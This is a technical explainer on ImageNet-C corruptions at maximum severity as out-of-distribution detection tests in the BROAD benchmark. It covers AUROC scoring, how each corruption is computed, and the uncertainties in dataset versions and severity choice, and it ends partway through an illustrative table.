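# ImageNet-C corruptions at maximum severity as a test of out-of-distribution detection: defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness

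## What the test measures and the terms it uses

ImageNet-C is a set of photographs that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich corrupted by computer in fifteen ways, each at five strengths. They released it in 2019 to measure how much accuracy image classifiers lose on poor-quality pictures. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) used four of the fifteen corruptions at the highest strength (defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness) to test whether software can detect that a picture is abnormal.

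The same corrupted images can be used to test whether a classifier still labels them correctly or whether a detector flags them as out-of-distribution. A flag would help when the classifier mislabels a blurred photograph of a terrier, but it is not obvious that anyone wants one when the classifier correctly labels a washed-out one. The test is hard to interpret mostly because damage that makes the classifier wrong is not necessarily damage that a detector should report.

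### The classifier and its photographs

An image classifier assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. ImageNet-1K, the dataset behind this test, has 1,000 labels, some of them very narrow, such as the 120 for dog breeds. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the dataset's creators queried image search engines for each class, translated the queries into languages such as Chinese and Dutch to find more pictures, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object. The 2012 version, which became the standard one, has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, fifty per class. Each image has one label.

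A classifier learns from the training images. Given a new photograph, it computes one number for each of the 1,000 classes, converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to 100% (a step called softmax), and outputs the most probable class. It cannot output "none of these" or "too blurry to tell", so even a plain grey rectangle gets one of the 1,000 labels.

Accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's output matches the official label. Guille-Escuret and colleagues use two classifiers, a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small local patterns) and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. On unaltered validation images, they report an accuracy of 74.2% for the ResNet-50 and 85.3% for the ViT.

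Those unaltered validation photographs are the test's "clean images", meaning only that they have not been corrupted. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 images from the separate test set by hand and found five labelling errors, but later work found a higher rate of errors in the validation set. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) started from 2,597 validation images to which an earlier re-annotation had given none of the 1,000 labels, and confirmed that 655 of them show something outside the list. Those 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set and could shift the detection results by about one percentage point at most.

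### Two ways for an image to be unfamiliar

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the classifier's training data, here ImageNet-1K. It is out-of-distribution, or OOD, if it comes from a different source or if somebody has altered it so that it no longer resembles the training data. The label therefore depends on the training set. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) use this point to criticize ImageNet-C in *LAION-C*. They searched LAION, a huge collection of images scraped from the web, and easily found images with the same sorts of blur and noise. Such damage, they argue, is no longer a shift for a model trained on LAION, but it is still one for a classifier trained only on ImageNet-1K.

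Researchers divide distribution shifts into two main types, one of which is covariate shift. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(*x*), differs between training and test, while the relation between an image *x* and its correct label *y*, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night, when the images look different but the correct label for a terrier is still "terrier".

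In a semantic shift, new kinds of object appear. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines it as a shift in which the test classes do not overlap with the training classes. For example, Rozumnyi and colleagues examined a photograph of a Denison barb that the ImageNet validation set labels as an electric ray. This fish is not among the 1,000 classes, so an ImageNet-1K classifier cannot identify it correctly.

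Every corruption in ImageNet-C is a covariate shift. Blur, noise, artificial snow and extra brightness change how a terrier looks in the image, but the correct label is still the same breed.

### Answering anyway, or raising a warning

A system can respond usefully to a damaged photograph in two ways. It can still give the right label, which is called robustness, or it can report a problem so that a person or a backup system takes over, which is called detection. Only detection is possible for the Denison barb, but either is possible for the blurred terrier. People usually prefer robustness in that case because the system can keep working without interrupting anyone.

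*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) observes that researchers more commonly use covariate shift to evaluate robustness, and that detection mainly concerns semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025) goes further and counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to handle them.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues want detection for covariate shifts as well, and they give several reasons:

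- Robustness can be hard to achieve, and it may be easier to raise a flag than to give a correct answer.
- Some earlier studies suggest that training a classifier to be robust costs it accuracy on ordinary images, although researchers have not settled the matter. Many detectors simply read the outputs of a classifier that already exists and leave its answers alone.
- Sometimes the shift is itself the thing one wants to know. A website may need to tell computer-generated images from photographs however well its classifier copes with them.
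- Some images contain only familiar objects and still have no single right label. A system that screens for dangerous items could see a knife next to a hat, output "hat", and pass the image as safe.

The last two reasons give little support for detecting the four corruptions. Few people need to know for its own sake that a photograph is too bright, and a terrier behind artificial snow still has one correct label. The case for detecting corruptions rests on the first two reasons, and it is stronger for some corruptions than for others. At maximum severity, the ResNet-50 classifies only 5.68% of the images with Gaussian noise correctly, so a warning would be far more useful than its answers. With brightness, it still classifies 55.64% correctly and the ViT 76.12%, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would mostly flag images that the ViT classifies correctly.

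A classifier's confidence can't be taken at face value, but comparing it across inputs can help detect abnormal ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and on average it assigned 91% probability to whichever digit it picked. They call this failing silently. But they also found that the top probability tends to be lower for wrong answers and abnormal inputs than for correct answers on normal ones, even when all of these probabilities look high. The whole method of scoring detectors builds on this difference.

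### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector computes one number for each image, the detection score. Here a higher score means a more abnormal image. The detector flags every image whose score is at least a chosen threshold τ. A low threshold catches most of the corrupted images but also flags many clean ones. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms, but the detector then misses more corrupted images.

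In an invented example, a detector gives three clean images scores of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and three corrupted images scores of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90. It should flag all three corrupted images. At a threshold of 0.50, it flags two of them and one clean image. At 0.65, it flags the same two and no clean images. The threshold has to drop to 0.20 for the detector to flag the third corrupted image, and it then also flags two of the three clean images.

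Which threshold is best depends on what a missed image costs and what a false alarm costs, and a benchmark cannot know either. AUROC avoids the choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image that the detector should flag gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image that it should not. With three images on each side there are nine pairs to check:

| | Clean, 0.10 | Clean, 0.30 | Clean, 0.60 |
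|---|---|---|---|
| **Corrupted, 0.20** | correct order | wrong order | wrong order |
| **Corrupted, 0.70** | correct order | correct order | correct order |
| **Corrupted, 0.90** | correct order | correct order | correct order |

Seven of the nine pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 78%. (A tie would count as half a pair.)

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and this area gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of corrupted images flagged (the true positive rate) against the share of clean images flagged (the false positive rate) as the threshold falls from its highest value. In the example, the curve climbs to 2/3 before the first false alarm, stays there while the false positive rate goes from 0 to 2/3, then rises to 1 for the final third. The area is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1, which is again 7/9. Hanley and McNeil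 set out this equivalence for medical tests in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982), where each pair is a diseased and a healthy subject and the score is how strongly the person reading the test suspects disease.

A detector that assigns scores at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. A result well below 50% means the score is informative but ranks the two kinds of input in the wrong order. Reversing all the scores in the example would give an AUROC of 2/9. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale on which 90% and above is excellent, 70% to 80% is fair and 50% to 60% is a fail, though they call it debatable and imprecise.

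AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, but it does not provide the threshold a real system would need. It also does not account for how rare damaged images are in practice, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

Papers disagree about which of the two groups of images to call the "positive" class. From here on, the positive class consists of the images that a detector should flag. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, as well as Rozumnyi and colleagues, instead treat in-distribution images as positive and give higher scores to more normal images.

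AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, provided the scores are negated when the classes are swapped, because the same pairs of images remain in the correct order. Hendrycks and Gimpel show this with the identity P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S is the score of a normal image and E is the score of an abnormal one.

Unlike AUROC, other measures change depending on which group counts as positive. A common one is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positives. The example here has only three images per group, so it uses 100% instead. If the corrupted images are positive, the detector must flag all three, and it wrongly flags two of the three clean ones, a rate of 67%. If the clean images are positive, it must accept all three, and it wrongly accepts one corrupted image, a rate of 33%, even though the scores are the same. Guille-Escuret and colleagues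 report only AUROC, under the name AUC, because they found such measures redundant with it. That simplifies their tables, but two detectors with equal AUROC can behave differently at a given threshold.

### BROAD and the place of the four corruptions in it

Guille-Escuret and four colleagues built the benchmark, which is called BROAD (Benchmarking Resilience Over Anomaly Diversity). They worked at institutions including the software company ServiceNow and the Montreal research institute Mila. They first posted the paper in 2023 and published it in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track of NeurIPS 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences.

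Their complaint was about how researchers tested detectors. Most evaluations used images of novel classes and nothing else, so a detector could do very well by specialising in the one kind of surprise that everybody expected. BROAD keeps ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data and sets twelve datasets against it, covering five kinds of shift:

| Kind of shift | Datasets | What the images are | Is there one right label? |
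|---|---|---|---|
| Novel classes | 3 | Photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes | No |
| Adversarial perturbations | 2 | Clean images with small pixel changes that an algorithm computed to mislead a classifier | Yes |
| Synthetic images | 2 | Output of two image generators, 25 pictures per class from each | Yes, the class requested |
| Corruptions | 4 | Defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness from ImageNet-C | Yes |
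| Multiple labels | 1 | 2,000 photographs that each show at least two of the known classes | No |

Each of the two adversarial attack methods counts once toward the total of twelve, although the authors ran both methods against both classifiers, producing four sets of attacked images.

Corruptions are the largest group by number of datasets, but they get no extra weight in BROAD's overall score. BROAD averages results within each kind of shift first and then across the five kinds. The four corruptions therefore make up a fifth of the overall score, or a twentieth each, while the single multiple-labels dataset also makes up a fifth. A detector could fail completely on brightness with little effect on its overall score, which is a good reason to look at the four corruptions separately.

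Users have to assemble the full test before running it. ServiceNow's *BROAD* code downloads and prepares the component datasets. According to its instructions, users may not upload the prepared data to a public repository for licensing reasons.

The paper's main finding is that detectors that do well on novel classes are inconsistent on the other kinds of shift. With the ViT, one such detector reaches an AUROC of 95.76% on novel classes but 56.85%, not far above chance, on adversarial perturbations.

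## Making the corrupted images

A corruption in ImageNet-C is a short program that takes a photograph and returns a damaged copy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, ran their fifteen programs at five strengths on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which made 75 versions of each photograph and 3.75 million damaged copies in total. BROAD uses only four of the 75 versions.

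Corrupting images with programs has two advantages over collecting bad photographs. Nobody has to label the results, because a photograph of a terrier keeps its label when noise is added. Every version also contains the same photographs, so if a classifier does worse on the noisy version, the cause is the noise rather than harder subjects. However, the results are somewhat less realistic. For example, a real out-of-focus lens blurs near and far objects by different amounts, while the defocus program blurs the whole picture equally.

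### Fifteen corruptions in four groups

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | Defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Brightness belongs to the weather group because daylight varies. BROAD therefore uses one corruption from the noise group, one from blur, two from weather and none from digital.

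Real corruptions vary even at a fixed severity, so Hendrycks and Dietterich built in random variation where they could, such as by generating a different fog cloud for each image. Of the four corruptions in BROAD, Gaussian noise and snow include randomness, while defocus blur and brightness apply the same operation to every image.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on, so they discourage training on the fifteen corruptions and ask anyone who does so to report it. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring. One reason for the restriction is an earlier finding that a network trained on one type of blur does not necessarily handle other types well. Similarly, someone who tunes and tests a detector on Gaussian noise learns little about how it would handle unfamiliar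 inputs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues mostly chose detectors that need no abnormal images for training.

Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one per group, for tuning methods that have adjustable settings. These are speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (stronger or weaker colours). Later users sometimes count all nineteen corruptions together, as *SwordBench* (2026) does.

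Two of the extras closely resemble corruptions in BROAD. Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels, as defocus blur does, but gives distant ones less weight. Speckle noise is Gaussian noise that grows with the pixel's brightness. A detector tuned on these two would probably have an advantage on half of BROAD's corruptions, even though its developer had followed the rules.

### The settings

A digital photograph stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The programs for BROAD's four corruptions divide these numbers by 255 and do their arithmetic on a scale from 0 to 1. They then clip the results, replacing any below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1, and multiply by 255.

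The settings below come from the copy of the code in YAMLE, a machine learning package. Its developers say their copy differs from the original in three ways. It accepts other image sizes, omits an adversarial attack, and computes motion blur without the Wand library. By their account, the settings for full-size images are the original ones, and of BROAD's four corruptions only snow, which includes a motion blur step, should come out differently. Albumentations' *Defocus*, the manual page of an imaging library, partly confirms the defocus settings, since its default ranges match the smallest and largest values in YAMLE. Anyone who needs exact reproduction should still compare the numbers with the original repository.

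| Severity | Gaussian noise: standard deviation | Share of mid-grey values clipped | Defocus blur: disk radius in pixels | Pixels in the disk | Brightness: amount added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | almost none | 3 | 29 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.003% | 4 | 49 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.5% | 6 | 113 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5.4% | 8 | 197 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 18.8% | 10 | 317 | 0.5 |

The clipped shares and the pixel counts follow from the settings by calculation. Snow has seven settings and gets its own table further down.

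### Gaussian noise

For every colour value *x* in the picture, the program draws a random number *z* from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and computes

*x*′ = clip(*x* + σ*z*),

where σ is the standard deviation in the table. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose this corruption because such noise can appear in photographs taken in poor light.

At severity 5, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.38, or about 97 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A mid-grey value of 0.5 stays in range only if the noise lies between −0.5 and +0.5, which is within 0.5 / 0.38 = 1.32 standard deviations of zero. A normal draw falls outside that range 18.8% of the time, so 18.8% of mid-grey values are clipped, half of them to 0 and half to 1.

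The noise is drawn separately for red, green and blue, so grey pixels become coloured. At severity 5, a plain grey wall turns into multicoloured speckle, and nearly half of all mid-grey pixels have at least one clipped colour value.

The noise does the most harm to fine detail. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, on different hairs in a terrier's coat, have red values of 100 and 150 out of 255. Each gets its own random noise value, and the difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of about 137. Before clipping, the darker pixel comes out lighter than its neighbour 36% of the time, so a single pair of pixels is weak evidence of which hair was darker.

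Larger shapes remain much clearer because the noise averages out over many pixels. The average of the independent noise values in a 10 by 10 pixel patch has a standard deviation of only 0.038, or about 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. A viewer who steps back can usually still make out a dog.

Clipping limits this averaging. In a completely black area, pixels can't get any darker, so the program sets negative draws to 0 and keeps the positive ones, which raises the average to about 39 out of 255. In a completely white area, the average falls to about 216 for the same reason. Even a perfect average over a large area would therefore have less contrast than the original.

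### Defocus blur

For defocus blur, the program replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disk around it, separately for red, green and blue. This roughly imitates an unfocused lens, which spreads each point of light over a small disk. The program also softens the edge of the disk slightly, which the calculations here leave out.

At severity 5, the disk has a radius of 10 pixels. It contains the 317 pixels whose horizontal distance *a* and vertical distance *b* from the centre satisfy *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100, so each contributes 1/317 of the result. The disk is 21 pixels across, in a picture 224 pixels wide.

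Defocus blur spreads the brightness of a single white pixel on a black background, 255, over 317 pixels, which leaves each of them with 0.8. That is less than one step on the brightness scale, so a small enough detail, such as the glint in a dog's eye, can disappear completely.

The blur also removes fine patterns, such as alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. When the disk is centred on a white stripe, it covers 159 white pixels and 158 black ones, and the average is 127.9. When it is centred on a black stripe, the numbers swap and the average is 127.1. The difference between neighbouring stripes falls from 255, the largest possible, to less than one brightness level, so the stripes become plain grey.

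A sharp boundary between black and white becomes a gradient about 20 pixels wide. The outline of a large dog remains recognisable, but the fur, the whiskers and the shape of the eyes are lost. This matters because 120 of the 1,000 labels are dog breeds, and a classifier may still be able to tell that the animal is a dog but not which terrier it is.

Defocus blur and Gaussian noise both make fine detail unusable, but noise fills the picture with detail that was not in the scene, while blur leaves it smoother than almost any clean photograph. Blur hardly changes the overall colours and brightness, because the weights in its disk-shaped kernel add up to 1.

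### Brightness

To brighten an image, the program first converts each pixel from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is the kind of colour, such as orange or blue. Saturation is how far the colour is from grey. Value is the largest of the three colour numbers. The program adds the amount in the table to the value, clips it at 1, and converts the pixel back to red, green and blue. This avoids washing out the colours, which adding 0.5 directly to red, green and blue would do.

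At severity 5, it adds 0.5. Every pixel whose largest colour number was at least half of the maximum ends up with a value of exactly 1, however bright it was before. Two pixels from a brown coat, one in shade and one in sunlight, show what this means:

| | Red, green, blue before | Value before | Value after adding 0.5 and clipping | Red, green, blue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fur in shade** | 160, 120, 80 | 0.63 | 1 | 255, 191, 128 |
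| **Fur in sunlight** | 240, 180, 120 | 0.94 | 1 | 255, 191, 128 |

The two pixels have the same hue and saturation because their colour numbers are in the same proportion, 4:3:2. They differed only in value, and the program has removed that difference, so no later processing can recover it. Grey pixels from 128 upward all become pure white.

The amount of damage therefore depends on the photograph. A white terrier in daylight loses most of its shading because nearly all of its pixels start in the upper half of the range, while a black dog at dusk loses almost nothing. If no pixel has a value above 0.5, the program clips nothing, and subtracting 0.5 from every value would restore the original, apart from rounding.

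Shadows can also take on blotches of colour that were barely present in the original. Raising the value while keeping hue and saturation means multiplying all three colour numbers by the same factor, which is large for a nearly black pixel. A pixel of (10, 8, 6) becomes roughly (138, 110, 83), so an unnoticeable difference of two steps between red and green grows to about 28.

Brightening an image leaves its edges and textures in place, so a classifier that relies on them can often still assign the right label. This is consistent with the results in BROAD, where the ResNet-50 classifies more than half of the brightened images correctly and far fewer of the noisy ones.

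### Snow

Snow takes the most steps. At severity 5, the program works as follows:

1. It draws one random number for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.3.
2. It cuts out the middle of this random layer and enlarges it 2.5 times, which turns single pixels into small blobs.
3. It sets every number below 0.85 to zero. The blobs that remain are the snowflakes.
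4. It smears the flakes along a line 25 pixels long, at an angle that it chooses at random for each picture, so that they look as if they were moving.
5. It whitens the photograph by mixing 55% of the original with 45% of a pale, nearly colourless version.
6. It adds the layer of flakes to the photograph, adds the same layer again after turning it by 180 degrees, and clips the result.

The last step puts a copy of each flake on the opposite side of the picture. Real snow doesn't have this symmetry, but most people would not notice it in the images.

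| Severity | Mean of the random layer | Enlargement | Threshold | Smear length in pixels | Spread of the smear | Share of the original photograph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 21 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.9 | 25 | 8 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 25 | 8 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.85 | 25 | 12 | 55% |

The settings do not all rise with severity. The flakes are largest at severity 4 and considerably smaller at severity 5. The share of random numbers that clear the threshold goes from 9% at severity 1 to 16% at severity 2, back to 12% at severity 3, and then to 16% for the last two. (Enlarging the layer blends neighbouring numbers, so a smaller share of the final picture is snow.)

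From severity 4 to severity 5, the mean and the threshold stay the same, so the amount of snow hardly changes. The flakes become finer and their smears more even. The end of a smear gets 61% of the weight of its centre at severity 5, compared with 4% at severity 1, which makes the streaks longer and fainter. The program also keeps less of the photograph and whitens it more. Much of the extra difficulty at severity 5 may therefore come from the whitening rather than from heavier snowfall.

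To see what the whitening does, take a dark green pixel from a fir tree, with colour numbers (20, 80, 20). The program first computes its grey level, a weighted average in which green counts most:

0.299 × 20 + 0.587 × 80 + 0.114 × 20 = 55.

It multiplies this by 1.5 and adds half of the full range, which gives 55 × 1.5 + 127.5 = 210, a pale grey. It compares this with each of the original colour numbers and keeps whichever is larger, here 210 all three times. Then it mixes the two versions:

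- Red and blue become 0.55 × 20 + 0.45 × 210 = 106.
- Green becomes 0.55 × 80 + 0.45 × 210 = 139.

The dark green has turned into a greyish green of (106, 139, 106) before any snow is added. Its green value was four times its red value and is now only 1.3 times as large. If the snow streaks at that pixel add 50 to each channel, it ends up at (156, 189, 156).

Bright areas lose more detail. For a grey pixel, the mixture at severity 5 is 1.225 times the original level plus 0.225, on a scale from 0 to 1, so any grey of 162 or more out of 255 becomes pure white even where there are no flakes. Snow at severity 5 therefore combines a milder form of the brightness corruption with a loss of colour and a layer of streaks that hides some edges and creates false ones.

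In the smearing step, YAMLE's adapted code also departs from what its developers intended. A comment in its rewritten motion blur describes the starting line of the smear as horizontal, but the code fills in a vertical one. The snow program then turns this line by 45 to 135 degrees, so the snow blows sideways instead of falling more or less downward. The mistake probably matters little to a classifier.

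### Downloading the images or computing them

Researchers can download the corrupted images that Hendrycks and Dietterich released, or make them by running the programs on their own copy of the ImageNet validation set. The instructions for the original repository, which also appear in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend the released files, because everyone then tests on identical images. Running the noise or snow program again without fixing the random seed produces different noise and flakes.

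Each corrupted picture is also easy to match with its original, because the released files keep their ImageNet names, such as ILSVRC2012_val_00000293.JPEG. The GitHub page for a project called DDA shows the files sorted into folders by corruption, then by severity, then by class.

Computing the corrupted images avoids a large download, and several packages make it fairly simple. *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, on PyPI (the public index of Python software), provides a single function that takes a 224 by 224 pixel image, the name of a corruption and a severity. *imagecorruptions imaug*, also on PyPI, extends the corruption code to images of any size and shape. Its developers also rewrote the motion blur so that it doesn't need the Wand library.

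Picture size matters because the programs measure blur in pixels. If someone applies the severity-5 blur to a photograph 500 pixels wide and then shrinks it to 224, the blur radius shrinks from 10 pixels to about 4.5, which is close to severity 2. The developers of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, made their own edition of ImageNet-C, which recomputes the images with fixed random draws. According to the notes for a later version, they had to fix the order of cropping and resizing, as well as the file encoding.

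Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEGs. JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less exactly, and Gaussian noise consists largely of fine detail, so compression adds a second, weaker corruption to the released Gaussian noise images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found that JPEG compression can greatly change a network's accuracy. They trained an Inception v3 network on noisy pictures and tested it on Gaussian noise at severity 5. It classified 57% of the pictures correctly when the noise was computed in memory, without saving them as JPEGs, but only 10% of the released files. In one example, it correctly identified a space shuttle with 99% confidence in the uncompressed picture but labelled the compressed one a submarine, although a person can hardly tell the two apart.

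That network was a special case because it had learned to handle one particular kind of noise, which the compression altered. The gap was much smaller for an ordinary Inception v3. Averaged over all five severities, its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 40.3% on images corrupted in memory and 36.6% on the released files. BROAD's classifiers are closer to the ordinary network, so a gap of a few percentage points seems more likely for them than one of 47.

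For defocus blur, the ordinary network fell further, from 40.3% to 31.1%. Ford and colleagues attribute the gaps to compression, but this gap is harder to explain by compression because a blurred picture has little fine detail left for JPEG to damage. Picture size is another possible cause. Inception v3 normally takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and a disk of fixed radius blurs a larger picture less. If the pictures in memory were larger than the released ones, weaker blur would explain part of the gap.

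Ford and colleagues have no in-memory results for snow because they had trouble installing some of the software that the programs depend on. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) makes the distinction clearest by listing "in memory" and "on disk" versions as separate corruptions, including for all four types in BROAD.

### How BROAD gets its four sets

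It is less clear which version BROAD uses. Its dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, describes the benchmark as sixteen parts. Nine come from that page, and the other seven, including the four corruptions, come from elsewhere. The card describes the corruptions as existing parts of ImageNet-C at strength 5 out of 5, which suggests that BROAD uses the released JPEGs.

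The instructions for the script that assembles BROAD do not make clear whether it computes the four corruptions from the clean ImageNet photographs or downloads only the parts of ImageNet-C it needs. According to ServiceNow, most of the building time, a couple of hours, goes into downloading two auxiliary datasets, ImageNet and COCO. COCO is a collection of everyday scenes that supplies the photographs with multiple labels. The instructions do not list ImageNet-C as a third large download, which is consistent with either possibility.

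The number of images is also uncertain. A complete ImageNet-C set has 50,000 images for each corruption at each severity, so the four corruptions at maximum severity would total 200,000. The card gives no count for these images, though it lists 5,000 for each of the four adversarial sets.

The published accuracies suggest that each corrupted set had 5,000 images rather than 50,000. For the ResNet-50, Guille-Escuret and colleagues report 15.04% on defocus blur, 5.68% on Gaussian noise, 15.58% on snow and 55.64% on brightness. All four figures are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, as they would be with 5,000 images, where each image counts for 0.02 points. With 50,000 images, about half of such figures should end in an odd digit, and the chance that all four would end in an even digit is about 6%.

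This reading is also consistent with how Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted their own detector, for which they used 45,000 held-out validation images. If those came from the official 50,000, then 5,000 were left for testing, so the results are probably based on about 5,000 photographs per corruption.

The card lists 36,157 clean images, all from the official validation set. Together with the 45,000 held-out images, that is more than the 50,000 images in the set, so the two groups must overlap if the held-out images also came from there. An overlap would mean that some of the clean photographs were used both to fit that detector and to test it. Most of the other detectors would be unaffected, because they do not learn from the held-out images.

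## Choosing the severity level

Guille-Escuret and colleagues use all four corruptions only at severity 5. They say they wanted challenging conditions in which robustness is difficult, because effective detection is important there. This assumes that classifiers do badly at severity 5, which the published accuracies only partly support.

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept | ViT accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept |
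|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.2% | | 85.3% | |
| Defocus blur | 15.0% | 20% | 42.1% | 49% |
| Gaussian noise | 5.7% | 8% | 42.9% | 50% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 21% | 56.8% | 67% |
| Brightness | 55.6% | 75% | 76.1% | 89% |

The reason clearly holds for the ResNet-50 on blur, noise and snow. It is weaker for the ViT, which keeps about half of its accuracy on blur and noise and two thirds on snow.

At maximum severity, brightening adds only 9.2 percentage points to the ViT's error rate, raising it from 14.7% on clean images to 23.9%. The ViT is still more accurate on brightened images than the ResNet-50 is on clean ones. A detector that flagged every brightened image would raise about eleven alarms for each error that the brightening added to the ViT's results. For the ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, the ratio is about three alarms for every two added errors.

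### Severity 5 means different things for different corruptions

The severity number gives the order of the versions of one corruption but can't be used to compare different corruptions, because their settings (a standard deviation for noise, a radius for blur, an added amount for brightness) have no common unit. Hendrycks and Dietterich knew this and observed that fog often hides an object's class more than brightness does.

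Even closely related corruptions can start to reduce accuracy at different severity levels. *SwordBench* reports the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. Gaussian noise visibly reduces CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, but shot noise only from severity 4.

Rescaling the levels once and for all can't fix the problem either, because the ranking of the corruptions depends on the classifier. Gaussian noise is by far the most harmful of the four for the ResNet-50, but for the ViT it is almost exactly as harmful as defocus blur.

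At maximum severity, brightness does much less damage than noise, which complicates any comparison between corruptions in BROAD. A detector that does well on noise and badly on brightness may be poor at recognising brightness in particular, or it may just respond to the amount of damage. Results at a single severity can't separate these two explanations.

### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich did not rely on a single severity when they measured robustness. They pointed out that a corruption such as Gaussian noise can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength, so they added up a classifier's errors over all five levels. They then divided by the errors of AlexNet, an older and weaker network, to make easy and hard corruptions more comparable. The result is the corruption error (CE):

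CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ is the share of images that the classifier mislabels at severity 1, A₁ is the share that AlexNet mislabels, and so on up to severity 5. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the fifteen corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, any other baseline would work.

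Suppose a classifier mislabels 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the images at the five severities, and AlexNet mislabels 50%, 65%, 80%, 95% and 100%. The corruption error (CE) is the sum of the classifier's error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 280/390, or 72%. At severity 5 alone, the ratio would be 90/100, or 90%, and the two networks would look almost equally bad. Most of the classifier's advantage is at the milder levels, where AlexNet already mislabels at least half the images.

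A classifier can have a low CE simply because it makes few errors on any kind of image. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative CE, which subtracts the clean error from each term before summing. If the invented classifier mislabels 25% of clean images and AlexNet 45%, the relative CE is (280 − 125) / (390 − 225), or 94%. By this measure, corruption raises the classifier's error nearly as much as it raises AlexNet's.

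Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar for real networks. Their ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but the relative mCE, which measures how much error rises from clean to corrupted images, suggested that robustness itself had declined from AlexNet to the ResNets.

The ResNet-50's results also show that brightness is unusual among BROAD's four corruptions. Its CE, averaged over all five levels, is 80% for Gaussian noise, 78% for snow, 75% for defocus blur and 57% for brightness. On clean images it makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%). Brightness therefore leaves its advantage over AlexNet almost unchanged, while the other three corruptions remove about half of it.

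### What a test at severity 5 alone can miss

Detection probably gets easier as corruption becomes more severe, so testing only at maximum severity gives good and mediocre detectors similar results. If a detector's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 for both clean and corrupted images, and the corruption shifts the average score by *d*, the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *x*.

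In the invented example below, each severity level adds 1 to *d* for detector A and 0.8 for detector B. The last two columns give the share of corrupted images that each detector flags when its threshold allows false alarms on 5% of clean images.

| Severity | AUROC, A | AUROC, B | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 71.4% | 26% | 20% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 87.1% | 64% | 48% |
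| 3 | 98.3% | 95.5% | 91% | 77% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 100% | 99% |

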